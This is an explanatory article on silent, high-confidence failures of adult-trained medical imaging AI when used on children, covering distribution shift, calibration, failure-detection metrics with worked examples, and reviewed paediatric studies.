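# Silent failures of medical AI on children and other underrepresented patients, and how to detect them without retraining

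## What a silent failure is and how it is measured

A silent failure of a medical AI model is a wrong output with a high confidence score, so nothing prompts anyone to check it. The risk is greatest for patients who are rare in the model's training data. The best-documented case is a model trained on data from adults and used on children, especially infants.

A model that outlines the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, in ultrasound images can fail silently if it was developed on recordings of adults and a clinic runs it on a three-month-old. It may draw a smooth, closed outline in roughly the right place but cut off part of the chamber, without any warning. Cardiologists use such outlines to compute the ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the ventricle pumps out with each beat. If the chamber holds 10 millilitres when full and 4 after it contracts, the ejection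 fraction is (10 − 4) / 10, or 60%. If the outline of the full chamber takes in only 7.5 millilitres, the result is (7.5 − 4) / 7.5, about 47%. This error puts the measurement for a healthy heart below 50%, the level under which *VIDS-Seg* (Fischer and Özkan Elsen, 2026) counts an infant's heart as malfunctioning. *VIDS-Seg* describes the danger that a model will produce plausible outlines for most children but make systematic errors on the youngest, with no sign of trouble in the output.

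### Training, use and the gap between them

In training, software adjusts a model's internal numbers until its outputs match the reference answers on a set of examples. For the heart model, an example is an image paired with an expert's outline. Developers hold some examples back. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, distinguish the training set from a validation set, for monitoring training, and a test set, which developers should use only at the end. At inference time, when the finished model processes a new patient, no reference answer exists, so nobody can readily measure its performance. The test score serves as a substitute, but it is a fair one only if the new patients resemble the test patients.

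A good overall accuracy score can hide frequent errors in a subgroup, which is a set of patients who share a trait, such as an age band, and for whom accuracy can be measured separately. If infants make up 2% of a test set and the model is wrong on half of them, those errors lower overall accuracy by only one percentage point.

A distribution shift is a difference between the patients or images a model was trained on and those it is used on. If X is the image and Y is the right answer, the probability of a given pair is P(X, Y) = P(Y|X) × P(X), where P(Y|X) is how often that answer is right for such an image and P(X) is how often such an image appears. Different shifts change different factors in this product.

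Covariate shift is a change in the inputs, P(X), that leaves the relation between input and answer, P(Y|X), the same. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) lists scanners, imaging protocols and patient populations among the causes of this shift. For example, an infant's heart is smaller and beats faster than an adult's, but the rule for identifying the ventricle wall in an image is the same. A model trained on adults may still fail on infants because, as Castro and colleagues explain, learning works only where the training data cover the range of variation in the new patients. Outside that range, the model had no examples from which to learn the rule, even if the rule still holds.

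A prevalence shift changes P(Y), how common a disease is, so the same finding can imply a different chance of disease in different clinics. If a finding is ten times as frequent in sick patients as in healthy ones, a patient who has it has a 9% chance of being sick where one patient in 100 is sick, and a 53% chance where one in ten is. Developers can correct for this if they know the disease's new prevalence.

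The most difficult shift is a change in P(Y|X), where the same input means something different in different patients. A resting heart rate of 140 beats a minute is normal in a newborn but alarming in an adult. Castro and colleagues distinguish two causes of this shift in imaging: a disease may appear differently in the anatomy (manifestation shift), or experts at two sites may label the same image by different rules (annotation shift). Correcting manifestation shift requires strong assumptions about how the disease differs, and correcting annotation shift may require experts to relabel images.

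Inputs and prevalence can also shift at the same time, which Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) treat as a separate case in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*. They argue that detecting a shift is not enough, because the remedy depends on its type.

An input unlike the training data, called out-of-distribution (OOD), does not necessarily produce a wrong output. Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* that every scan from a new hospital is technically OOD, though perhaps only some will lead to errors. Errors can also occur on inputs that resemble the training data.

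### From raw scores to a confidence score

A classifier, a model that assigns an image to one of several classes, first computes a raw score z for each class. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

p₁ = exp(z₁) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …), and likewise for every other class.

The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the results add up to one. With raw scores of 4 for "normal" and 1 for "reduced function", the exponentials are 54.6 and 2.7, and the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05. The model outputs the class with the highest probability, and that probability is the simplest confidence score. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) uses it as the baseline. Any number can be a confidence score if it tends to be lower when the output is wrong, even if it isn't a probability.

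Segmentation means marking which pixels belong to a structure, and a segmentation model applies the same arithmetic at each pixel. In the heart model, the last layer computes two raw scores per pixel, "ventricle" and "background", and softmax converts them into probabilities. The outline runs where the probability of "ventricle" crosses 0.5. A common measure of doubt at a pixel is its entropy, −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), which peaks at p = 0.5 and falls to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. A clinic that must accept or reject a whole outline needs one number per image, so someone has to choose how to combine thousands of pixel values. A plain average has the known flaw that it tends to be higher for large structures, because they have long edges and pixels along an edge are nearly always doubtful.

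### The four outcomes

The clinic accepts outputs whose confidence score is at or above a threshold and defers the rest to a clinician. *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger, 2023) sorts the results by whether the output is right and whether the confidence is high.

| | High confidence (accept) | Low confidence (defer) |
|---|---|---|
| **Output right** | Correct and accepted (true negative) | False alarm (false positive) |
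| **Output wrong** | Silent failure (false negative) | Detected failure (true positive) |

Here, "positive" means that the output is a failure, not that the patient is ill. A silent failure is a false negative because the score missed it. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) instead count correct outputs as positives, so a silent failure is a false positive. Anyone comparing figures across papers has to check which convention each paper uses.

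A silent failure occurs when the model is wrong and its confidence score doesn't flag the error. Developers can therefore reduce silent failures by making the model more accurate or by making the score better at identifying its errors. Whether an error is silent also depends on the threshold, since a wrong output with confidence 0.85 is silent at a threshold of 0.8 but detected at 0.9. A clinic could eliminate silent failures by deferring every patient, but then the model would serve no purpose.

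### Why good calibration is not enough

A model is well calibrated when its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 80% of the outputs with probability 0.8 are right. Even a perfectly calibrated model can fail silently. If it gives 1,000 outputs a probability of 0.95, 50 of them are wrong, and at a confidence threshold of 0.9 all 50 are silent failures.

Calibration is also an average over everyone in the sample. Suppose 950 of those patients are adults and 50 are infants, and the model is wrong about 30 of the adults and 20 of the infants. It is still right about 95% of patients overall, but only 60% of the infants.

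Failure detection needs confidence scores that rank wrong outputs below right ones. Bernhardt and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary models that give identical outputs. In the first, confidence equals the true chance of being right. In the second, it equals 0.9 plus a tenth of that chance, so it never falls below 0.9. In a simulation of 10,000 cases, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.02 for the first model and 0.45 for the second. Both scores separated right from wrong outputs equally well because they ranked the cases in the same order, so a clinic would only have to set a different threshold. Conversely, a model that is right 70% of the time and gives every output a confidence of 0.7 is perfectly calibrated but useless for finding errors.

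Temperature scaling, a standard way to correct calibration, divides all raw scores by one fitted number. Dividing the 4 and 1 above by 2 lowers the top probability from 0.95 to 0.82. With two classes, this lowers the confidence of every output but does not change their ranking, so errors that ranked above correct outputs still do.

### Measures of accuracy and of failure detection

For a diagnostic model, sensitivity is the share of ill patients the model classifies as ill, and specificity is the share of healthy patients it classifies as healthy. In failure detection, sensitivity is the share of wrong outputs that the score flags for review, and specificity is the share of correct outputs that it does not flag.

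The usual measure for outlines is the Dice score, which is twice the area shared by the predicted and reference regions, divided by the sum of their areas. If a prediction of 900 pixels and a reference of 1,100 pixels share 800 pixels, the Dice score is 1,600 / 2,000 = 0.8. No single Dice score separates good outlines from failed ones, so where no natural cut-off exists, Zenk and colleagues prefer to treat 1 − Dice as a graded amount of error.

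Unlike sensitivity and specificity, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does not depend on the choice of threshold. The curve plots sensitivity against 1 − specificity at every threshold, and the area under it equals the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. A model can have one AUROC for telling ill patients from healthy ones and a quite different AUROC for telling its own wrong outputs from its right ones.

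### Ten patients, worked by hand

Suppose a classifier has processed ten patients whose true diagnoses are known, and three of its outputs are wrong. The table lists the patients from the highest confidence to the lowest. For each row, coverage is the share of patients whose outputs the clinic accepts if it accepts that row and every row above it. Selective risk is the share of those accepted outputs that are wrong.

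| Patient | Confidence | Output | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | right | 10% | 0/1 = 0 |
| 2 | 0.97 | **wrong** | 20% | 1/2 = 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.95 | right | 30% | 1/3 = 0.333 |
| 4 | 0.92 | right | 40% | 1/4 = 0.250 |
| 5 | 0.90 | right | 50% | 1/5 = 0.200 |
| 6 | 0.85 | right | 60% | 1/6 = 0.167 |
| 7 | 0.80 | right | 70% | 1/7 = 0.143 |
| 8 | 0.70 | **wrong** | 80% | 2/8 = 0.250 |
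| 9 | 0.62 | right | 90% | 2/9 = 0.222 |
| 10 | 0.55 | **wrong** | 100% | 3/10 = 0.300 |

At a threshold of 0.75, the clinic accepts seven outputs and defers three. Patients 8 and 10 are detected failures, patient 9 is a false alarm, and patient 2 is a silent failure. The sensitivity of failure detection is 2/3 and its specificity is 6/7. Pairing each of the seven right outputs with each of the three wrong ones gives 21 pairs. The right output has the higher confidence in 14 of them, so the AUROC is 0.67.

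The risk-coverage curve plots the last column against the one before it. With a useful score, the curve starts low and climbs as the clinic accepts less certain outputs. Here it jumps to 0.5 almost at once because of patient 2. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) summarizes the curve in one number, and lower is better. The simplest way to calculate it, which Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024) set out in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, is to average the ten risks, which gives 2.365 / 10 = 0.237. If the three errors had been at the bottom of the list, the AURC would have been 0.065. Ordering the patients at random would give 0.3 on average, which is the model's error rate, so this score is only slightly better than chance.

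The error on patient 2 accounts for 0.193 of the AURC of 0.237 because it enters nine of the ten fractions, several of which have small denominators. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, consider this weight excessive, partly because an apparent error at high confidence can turn out to be a mistake in the reference answer. They instead divide the number of accepted errors by all ten patients at every step, so patient 2 counts three times as much as patient 8, compared with nearly six times in the AURC.

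Researchers also disagree about whether to report the AUROC or the AURC. Bernhardt and colleagues favour the AUROC because a more accurate model gets a lower risk-coverage curve even if its score is no better at finding errors. Jaeger and colleagues reply, in effect, that patients are exposed to the whole system, and that a method can raise its AUROC by causing extra errors that are easy to spot. The dispute matters most for methods that alter the model's outputs, because when a hospital compares several scores for one fixed model, accuracy is the same for all of them.

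AURC figures from different papers are not always comparable. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) joins the points with straight lines and divides the area by the width of the range, which would change the figure for these ten patients from 0.237 to 0.246. An AURC computed on a few dozen infants is also much less reliable than one computed on thousands of adults. Zhou and colleagues prove that the usual estimates are generally biased when the sample is finite, although the bias shrinks as the sample grows.

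## Why models trained on adults make errors on children

Medical AI models trained on adults usually perform worse on children. In *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging*, Laborie, Lee and colleagues (2026) screened 5,642 abstracts for studies that ran an adult-trained model on children's images without first adapting it. Of the 20 studies that qualified, 18 reported a drop in performance. The drop was largest at age two and under, whatever the model's task, and it shrank as the children's anatomy approached an adult's.

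The count of 18 out of 20 overstates how much is known. Several studies had 30 children or fewer, and every study used old images instead of following a tool in use. Laborie and colleagues count 16 separate groups of children, but their tables list the same 5,856 chest X-rays from a hospital in Guangzhou under two pneumonia studies, and the same public set of 359 CT scans under two studies of organ outlines. In many studies, the researchers ran the tool only on children and took the adult figure from an earlier paper or the manufacturer. At least one supposed drop is doubtful, because a program that outlines brain regions had a higher Dice score on children aged two to four (0.82) than on adults (0.715).

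Models also tend to lose accuracy at any new hospital, as Laborie and colleagues acknowledge, so part of a gap between adults and children may be unrelated to age. The most convincing studies therefore compare children of different ages from the same source. If errors rise steadily from ten-year-olds to infants within one source, a change of hospital can't explain the increase.

### Few children in the training data

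Training adjusts a model to reduce its average error over all the examples. If 1% of the patients are children, that average is

0.99 × (error on adults) + 0.01 × (error on children).

If children make up 1% of the training data, halving the error on them from 0.4 to 0.2 lowers the average error by only 0.002. Lowering the error on adults by 0.003 improves the average more, even if it does nothing for children. If the data contain no infants, two rules that differ only on infants have the same training error, so nothing in the training favours the right one.

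Children are about as rare in public data as in this example. In *Lack of children in public medical imaging data* (2025), Erdman, Heller and colleagues reviewed 180 public imaging datasets. The final version, published in *Nature Health* in April 2026, covers 203. According to AuntMinnie's news report on the final version, *Children ‘almost invisible’ in public imaging datasets*, 1.2% of patients (6,026 of 512,608) in the 135 datasets with usable ages were children. Children account for about 4% of imaging examinations in the United States. A third of the datasets included no ages. As Hua, Heller and colleagues point out in *Are children present in the public medical imaging datasets supporting AI development?*, this prevents anyone from using them to compare a model's accuracy across age groups.

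The shortage varies by type of image. *Was This AI Tool Tested in Children?* (2026), an article from Cincinnati Children's, the hospital that led the study, reports that for each image of a child, the datasets hold about 6 adult images in ultrasound, 128 in X-ray, 298 in MRI and 317 in CT. Ultrasound has the smallest gap, but in the 2025 version of the review, every child's ultrasound image came from a single dataset of heart recordings. In the same version, 70% of the children's X-rays came from a single collection for estimating bone age. Neither source is much help to a developer who wants to train a model on children's lungs.

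Much of the research on the subject uses four collections of chest X-rays, and few of the patients in them are children. In *Artificial intelligence in paediatric chest imaging*, Muringathuparambil, Maharaj and colleagues (2026) report that children make up under 1% of two of the collections (NIH and MIMIC-CXR), under 2% of CheXpert and about 3% of PadChest. Erdman and colleagues found that the children in NIH and PadChest are mostly older, with almost no infants.

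Information about age is also lost when researchers merge datasets. Of the 16 merged datasets in the 2025 review, eight drew on sources that recorded patients' ages, and all eight omitted the ages. One large merged dataset was made for MedSAM, a general-purpose model that outlines structures in medical images. Erdman and colleagues estimate that the dataset's 26 sources included 14 children among 8,508 patients.

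These counts cover only public data. Companies also train on private collections, and the review left out most of the children's cancer datasets in one large archive because access to them is restricted. A shortage of children also doesn't prove that a model will fail on them. Several studies reviewed by Laborie and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that the shortage matters. They found that adding children's scans to the training data greatly improved models' outlines of children's organs.

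### Normal anatomy that resembles adult disease

On a chest X-ray, radiologists judge the size of the heart by dividing its greatest width by the width of the chest. In adults, a ratio above 0.5 usually counts as cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. Infants have larger hearts relative to their chests, and a ratio of up to about 0.6 can be normal in a newborn. A model that applies the adult cut-off will therefore flag a newborn with a ratio of 0.55, even though the heart may be normal.

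The same ratio therefore means different things at different ages. This is a change in P(Y|X), the most difficult type of shift described above. The whole image also contains clues to the patient's age, such as bone development, and a model could in principle learn to judge the heart by the standard for that age. Its training data would need to include infants.

Erdman and colleagues tested whether adult models make this mistake. They trained classifiers for cardiomegaly on four collections of mostly adult X-rays, one each from Vietnam and Spain and two from the United States. They set each classifier's threshold to maximize sensitivity plus specificity on data from its own collection. Then they ran the classifiers on X-rays of healthy children aged up to ten from a Vietnamese children's hospital, so every flag was a false positive.

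Among healthy adults, the false positive rate showed no consistent trend with age. Among the children, it rose as age fell, whichever collection the classifier was trained on. The correlation between age and the false positive rate was −0.928, where −1 would be a perfect straight line. This measures how regular the trend is, not how large the errors are. *Lack of children in public medical imaging data*, a blog post by three of the researchers (Lu, Hua and Erdman), reports an error rate as high as 50% at ages zero to one.

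With a false positive rate of 50%, a flag carries very little information. Suppose 50 of 1,000 infants have an enlarged heart and the model finds all of them. It also flags 475 of the other 950, so only 50 of its 525 flags (under 10%) are correct.

Because all the children came from one hospital, differences between hospitals can't explain the trend within the group, but differences in how staff take the images might. Hospitals keep radiation doses low for children, which can reduce contrast, so Erdman and colleagues adjusted the children's images to match the contrast of the adult ones. The youngest children still had high false positive rates. The test doesn't show how much of the error comes from the heart itself. The thymus, a gland in the upper chest that is large in infants, can widen the shadow around the heart on an X-ray, and Muringathuparambil and colleagues list it among the normal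 features that adult models may misread. The test also can't measure how many enlarged hearts the models would miss, since none of the children had one.

A commercial product had the same problem in patients with a range of conditions. Shin and colleagues (2022), as summarized by Laborie and colleagues, ran Lunit Insight, a chest X-ray tool approved for adults, on 2,273 X-rays of patients under 18. It was right on 87.5%, compared with the 97% to 99% that the manufacturer reports for adults. Children aged two and under accounted for 81.5% of the errors, or about 230 of roughly 280. The odds ratio for age was 0.821, so if the researchers measured age in years, the odds of an error fell by about 18% with each additional year.

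When Shin and colleagues left out both the youngest group and all findings of cardiomegaly, accuracy rose to 96.9%, close to the adult figure. This suggests heart size is a large part of the problem, but they removed both at once, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

Lungs also change shape with age. On an X-ray, an infant's lungs look more triangular than an adult's, the diaphragm sits higher, and the heart fills more of the chest. Candemir and colleagues (2015) tested a program that outlines the lungs by fitting adult examples to a new image. Its Dice score was 0.95 on adults, 0.94 on children aged 11 to 17, 0.83 on those aged 2 to 10, and 0.37 on those under two, where the outline mostly missed the lungs. Neural networks trained on adults have since done much better overall, but Rajaraman and colleagues (2023) found that they still did worst on children under two.

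Models can also miss real abnormalities in children. Muringathuparambil and colleagues describe an infant with a large pericardial effusion, a build-up of fluid around the heart, which made the heart's outline on the X-ray huge and round. MedGemma, a Google model that describes medical images in words, described the heart size as normal and the lungs as clear. The same model had answered 84% of the questions correctly in a sample of 200 chest X-ray cases, compared with 77% for the best of three radiology residents. A single case can't show how often this happens, but it suggests a limit to the obvious remedy of raising the cut-off for infants. That would reduce false alarms for cardiomegaly but would not help a model that already misses a grossly enlarged heart outline.

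### Smaller targets

The largest drops in Laborie and colleagues' review are in the detection of lung nodules, small rounded spots on a chest CT that can be a sign of cancer. Hardie and colleagues (2023) tested two detectors trained on adults, using scans of 59 patients aged 4 to 17 with known or suspected cancer. FlyerScan relies on features that engineers designed by hand, such as measures of shape, while the other detector is a deep neural network built with the MONAI software. Salman and colleagues (2023) tested a Siemens product on 30 patients aged 12 to 18.

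| Detector | Sensitivity in adults | Sensitivity in children |
|---|---|---|
| FlyerScan | 83.9% | 68.4% |
| MONAI network | 95.5% | 53.1% |
| Siemens Lung CAD, 1 mm slices | 68–100% (earlier studies) | 39% |
| Siemens Lung CAD, 3 mm slices | 68–100% (earlier studies) | 26% |

Hardie and colleagues attribute the drop to nodule size. The nodules averaged 5.4 millimetres across in the children and 11.0 in the adults. A sphere 5.4 millimetres across has about an eighth the volume of one 11 millimetres across, so the detector has far less image data from each nodule. CT scanners record the body as a stack of slices, and thick slices make the problem worse. A 5.4-millimetre nodule spans about five slices that are 1 millimetre thick, but only about two that are 3 millimetres thick.

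Salman and colleagues' results support this explanation. When they counted only nodules within the software's size limits, its sensitivity rose from 39% to 68% on thin slices and from 26% to 49% on thick ones. A sensitivity of 68% is at the bottom of the range for adults. Size therefore seems to account for a good part of the shortfall, though the estimate is rough because the study had 30 patients.

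Nodules of 5 millimetres would presumably pose the same difficulty in an adult, so age here stands in for nodule size, which a hospital could measure directly. The problem is also not confined to infants, since most of these patients were teenagers.

The deep-network detector outperformed FlyerScan by about 12 percentage points on adults but trailed it by 15 on children. One possible reason is that a deep network learns its features from the training images, so they may fit adult nodules more closely than features designed by hand. A hospital that chose between these two products by their adult results would have picked the worse one for children.

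Children's images differ in quality as well as in content. AuntMinnieEurope's *Review highlights opportunities and risks of AI in pediatric imaging* mentions movement, limited cooperation and the need to minimize radiation exposure. In a second study of the same size, Salman and colleagues simulated scans at 75%, 50% and 25% of the normal dose. The Siemens detector found 24% to 27% of the nodules at every dose. Added noise from a lower dose apparently did not cause its failures, although a detector that already misses three-quarters of the nodules has little room to get worse.

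### Disease and growth that look different

Thyroid nodules are a possible example of manifestation shift, where the same disease looks different in different patients. Yang and colleagues (2023) tested an adult-trained model on ultrasound images from 139 patients aged 21 or under, 56 with malignant nodules and 83 with benign ones. Its sensitivity was 87.5%, close to the 87% its developers had measured on adults, but its specificity was 36.1%, compared with 52% on adults.

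The model flagged 49 of the 56 malignant nodules and wrongly flagged 53 of the 83 benign ones. Radiologists who looked at the same images wrongly flagged about 17 benign nodules on average, but they missed about 23 malignant ones, compared with 7 for the model. A different threshold would change this trade-off but probably would not close the gap between adults and children. Moving a threshold raises either sensitivity or specificity and lowers the other, whereas the model had the same sensitivity in children as in adults and lower specificity. It therefore seems to be worse at telling malignant nodules from benign ones in children. This comparison is shaky because the adult figures rest on just 99 nodules.

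Ha and colleagues (2025), by contrast, found that another thyroid model developed on adults, AI-Thyroid, performed almost as well on patients under 18. They tested it on 128 patients in two groups, one in South Korea and one in the United States. The AUROC was between 0.913 and 0.929, compared with 0.922 to 0.938 in earlier studies of adults. It was similar in both groups, even though 41% of the nodules were malignant in one and 18% in the other. This study is one of the two exceptions in Laborie and colleagues' review. If thyroid cancer simply looked different in young people, both models should have performed poorly. Either AI-Thyroid relies on features that are the same at all ages, or the earlier model's low specificity has some other cause. Ha and colleagues' patients were 15.5 years old on average, and half of Yang and colleagues' were over 17, so neither study has much bearing on small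 children.

Normal growth can also look like disease. In a growing child, a healthy vertebra may be slightly shorter at the front than at the back, making it wedge-shaped, like a vertebra with a compression fracture. Alqahtani and colleagues tested two programs made for adults. The programs mark points along the edges of each vertebra, calculate ratios between its heights, and report a fracture when the loss of height is large enough.

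In 2020, researchers tested a newer program, which uses 33 points, on 420 bone-density scans of patients aged 5 to 18, most of whom had brittle bones. It found 80% of all fractures but only 46% of mild ones, which the researchers said are hard to distinguish from normal wedging. Laborie and colleagues also say that such software often mistakes wedging for a fracture.

Wedging alone can't explain the worst result. In 2017 Alqahtani and colleagues tested the older program, which uses six points, on 137 children and found a sensitivity of 18% and a specificity of 97%. The high specificity means the program rarely mistook normal wedging for fractures. Its main error was missing real fractures. Many of these were probably in the upper chest, where vertebrae are hard to see on an X-ray and where, according to the review, children's fractures are more likely. Both programs are also semi-automated,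 so their operators may have caused some of the errors. Different users of the older program agreed only moderately.

Strokes provide a cleaner comparison, because Lhermitte and colleagues (2024) had measurements for both age groups. They trained three networks to outline stroke damage on MRI scans of adult brains, then ran them on 40 scans of 20 children aged one to four whose strokes had led to cerebral palsy. The networks' Dice scores fell from 0.54 on adults to 0.40 on children, from 0.68 to 0.48, and from 0.79 to 0.57. Even the best network scored only slightly higher on children than the weakest did on adults. The children's brains and their strokes both differed from those in the training data, and the study does not show which difference mattered more.

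### Shortcuts that stand in for disease

A model can also get the right answers for the wrong reason. If an irrelevant feature of the training images correlates with the diagnosis, the model may rely on that feature, called a shortcut, instead of signs of the disease.

Maleki, Ovens and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Machine Learning Models*, deliberately built a dataset in which every child had pneumonia and every adult was healthy. They combined 3,883 pneumonia X-rays from children with 8,851 normal X-rays from adults, so a model could classify every image correctly by recognizing a child's body. Their model was 99.7% accurate on test images from the same mixture. On 1,349 X-rays of healthy children, it classified 52 (3.86%) correctly and labelled the other 1,297 as having pneumonia.

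To find out what the model relied on, Maleki and colleagues calculated how much each pixel contributed to the output. In the example they show, anatomical structures and body position contributed most, not features of the lung.

This experiment shows that a model can get a near-perfect test score and still fail almost completely on a subgroup if the test images have the same flaw as the training images. The training data included many children, all of them ill, so the model's error rate doesn't measure how often a model trained only on adults fails on children. People who cite the 3.86% as evidence of that are misreading the experiment.

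Maleki and colleagues cite a review of models for diagnosing COVID-19 from chest images, which found that some teams had unintentionally used healthy images from children and COVID-19 images from adults. A model trained on such data could learn to distinguish children from adults instead of detecting the disease, and it would then tend to classify a sick child as healthy.

A model can also learn shortcuts from adult data alone, for example when the sickest patients have tubes and cables on the chest. Rollan-Martinez-Herrera, Díaz and colleagues (2024), in *CNNs trained with adult data are useful in pediatrics*, tried to prevent this before applying a pneumonia model to children. They discarded images with two or more external devices over the lungs and used an outline of the chest to direct the model there. This reduced the median share of the area outside the chest that influenced the output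 from 8.7% to 2.3%. Even with these precautions, the AUROC was 0.95 on adults and 0.82 on children aged one to five, so influence from outside the chest was evidently not the whole problem.

### Large pretrained models

A shortage of suitable images is one cause of the errors, so a model that has already learned from a vast number of images might make fewer of them. Foundation models are large networks that developers train on a broad collection of data and then adapt to particular tasks. In *From Adults to Children*, Inácio, Proença and Neves (2026) compared six foundation models with two conventional networks, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0.

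They adapted all eight models to chest X-rays of Vietnamese adults, with five possible labels: pneumonia, tuberculosis, lung tumour, other diseases and no finding. They used no children's images for the adaptation, then tested the models on other adults and on children. They adapted each model in three ways. In linear probing, they trained only a final layer that converts the model's internal description of an image into labels. In partial fine-tuning they also retrained the last block of the network, and in full fine-tuning they retrained the whole network.

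The table gives each model's AUROC, averaged over the five labels, for whichever version did best on children.

| Model | Original training data | Adults | Children | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO | Chest X-rays | 0.924 | 0.798 | 0.13 |
| MedCLIP | Medical images and text | 0.920 | 0.793 | 0.13 |
| BiomedCLIP | Images and text from biomedical articles | 0.854 | 0.750 | 0.10 |
| DINOv2 | Everyday images | 0.873 | 0.734 | 0.14 |
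| CLIP | Everyday images and text | 0.817 | 0.685 | 0.13 |
| BioViL-T | Chest X-rays and reports | 0.879 | 0.682 | 0.20 |
| DenseNet-121 | Everyday images | 0.884 | 0.664 | 0.22 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Everyday images | 0.754 | 0.508 | 0.25 |

Every model did worse on children than on adults, and none reached an AUROC of 0.80 on children. A hospital could get even worse results, because without labelled images of children it couldn't tell which version of a model to choose. With linear probing, BioViL-T had an AUROC of 0.81 on adults but 0.39 on children, which is worse than guessing, even though it had been trained on medical images.

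Pretraining affected the size of the drop on children. RAD-DINO and DINOv2 have the same architecture and size, but RAD-DINO learned from chest X-rays and DINOv2 from everyday images. With linear probing, the drop was 0.13 for RAD-DINO and 0.26 for DINOv2. More adaptation to adults also helped on average. The mean AUROC on children rose from 0.61 with linear probing to 0.69 with full fine-tuning, although the scores of MedCLIP and BiomedCLIP on children fell. Inácio and colleagues conclude that good results on adults do not reliably predict how much accuracy a model will lose on children, which agrees with Hardie and colleagues' experience with nodules.

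AUROC doesn't measure errors caused by a badly placed threshold, so Inácio and colleagues also calculated F1 scores at a fixed threshold of 0.5. F1 combines sensitivity with the share of positive results that are correct. The highest F1 score on children was 0.27, from a version of MedCLIP that scored 0.64 on adults. Part of that drop may come from differences in how common the diseases were in the two groups, because F1 usually falls when a disease is rarer.

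Inácio and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate age from other differences between the two datasets. The adult and child images came mostly from different collections, possibly with different equipment. Three radiologists examined each adult training image, and a disease counted as present if any of them reported it, whereas a single radiologist labelled each child's image. Annotation shift could therefore explain some of the drop. A few diseases were also so rare among the children that their AUROC is unreliable. The children's images come from the same collection in which Erdman and colleagues found the false alarms for cardiomegaly, so the two studies are not independent evidence.

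The benchmark is good evidence that foundation models do not remove the problem. It isolates the effect of age less well than the cardiomegaly test, which compared children of different ages within one collection.

### Where adult models held up

The second exception in Laborie and colleagues' review is a commercial tool that outlines organs in the head and neck so that radiotherapy can avoid them. Chen and colleagues (2024) tested it on 137 CT scans, 42 of them from 26 children aged 1 to 17, and found no significant difference between children and adults for any organ. Accuracy depended on the patient's position. When patients lay on their back, head first, 13 of the 16 outlines were good enough for clinical use. When they lay face down or rotated, the Dice score for some organs was between 0 and 0.1, in adults and children alike. Twenty-six children are too few to rule out a modest difference,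 and fewer still would have been infants, but the study shows that a shift unrelated to age can cause larger errors than age does.

Chest X-ray tools have also done well in some tests. *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis* (Agarwal, Rau and colleagues, 2025) applied a commercial adult tool to children's X-rays, about a fifth of which showed a relevant abnormality. With the adult threshold, its AUROC was 0.94. This is far better than the foundation models' results, although the two tests used different diseases and different children. Agarwal and colleagues also found a significant difference between ages 2 to 7 and 7 to 14. Neither group includes children under two, who accounted for most of the errors in Shin and colleagues' study.

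Rollan-Martinez-Herrera and colleagues argue that developers should often test adult models on children instead of training new ones, which is practical because testing takes far fewer images. Their own results support this less strongly than their paper's title implies. Their model was right on 75% of the children's images, but 73% of those children had pneumonia, so labeling every image as pneumonia would have been nearly as accurate. The AUROC of 0.82 is more encouraging. It indicates that the model ranked sick children above healthy ones fairly well and might do better with a threshold chosen for children.

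Morcos and colleagues (2023) used the same collection of 5,856 X-rays to test a different model, whose training data were more than 95% adult. Its AUROC was 0.74. Models trained on children have scored between 0.91 and 0.99 on that collection, though a model has an advantage when its training and test images come from the same hospital. The children were all between one and five years old, so the results don't cover infants.

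## Why nothing in the output warns of the error

When a model trained on adults makes errors on infants, those errors are more dangerous if nobody notices them. The model's confidence score, the hospital's audits, the patient's eventual diagnosis, or the clinician who reads the output could reveal an error, but each can fail to do so for a different reason.

### Confidence reflects a boundary, not familiarity

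A classifier's probability depends on the gap between its raw scores. Training widens the gap for examples well inside one class and leaves it narrow near the boundary between classes, but ordinary training doesn't require the gap to shrink for an input unlike anything in the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) argues that a classifier's uncertainty is about which known label fits best, not whether the input is familiar. A classifier trained on cats and dogs can confidently label an airplane a dog if the picture has some feature that separates dogs from cats.

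Many image networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The raw scores of a network built from these units follow straight lines with a limited number of bends, and after the last bend the line continues forever.

Suppose developers train a tiny model on adults' resting heart rates, nearly all between 50 and 140 beats a minute, to sort them into "normal" and "too fast". After training, the gap between the two raw scores at heart rate x is

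s(x) = 0.05 × max(0, x − 60) + 0.05 × max(0, x − 100) − 2,

and the probability of "too fast" is 1 / (1 + exp(−s)), which is softmax for two classes.

| Heart rate | Score gap s | Probability of "too fast" |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | −2 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 120 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 140 | 4 | 0.98 |
| 160 | 6 | 0.998 |
| 200 | 10 | 0.99995 |

A healthy newborn's heart can beat 160 times a minute. The model labels that rate "too fast" with more confidence than it gives to almost any adult in its training data. At low heart rates, the model's output is flat, so a rate of 20, which is an emergency, gets the same 88% probability of "normal" as a rate of 50.

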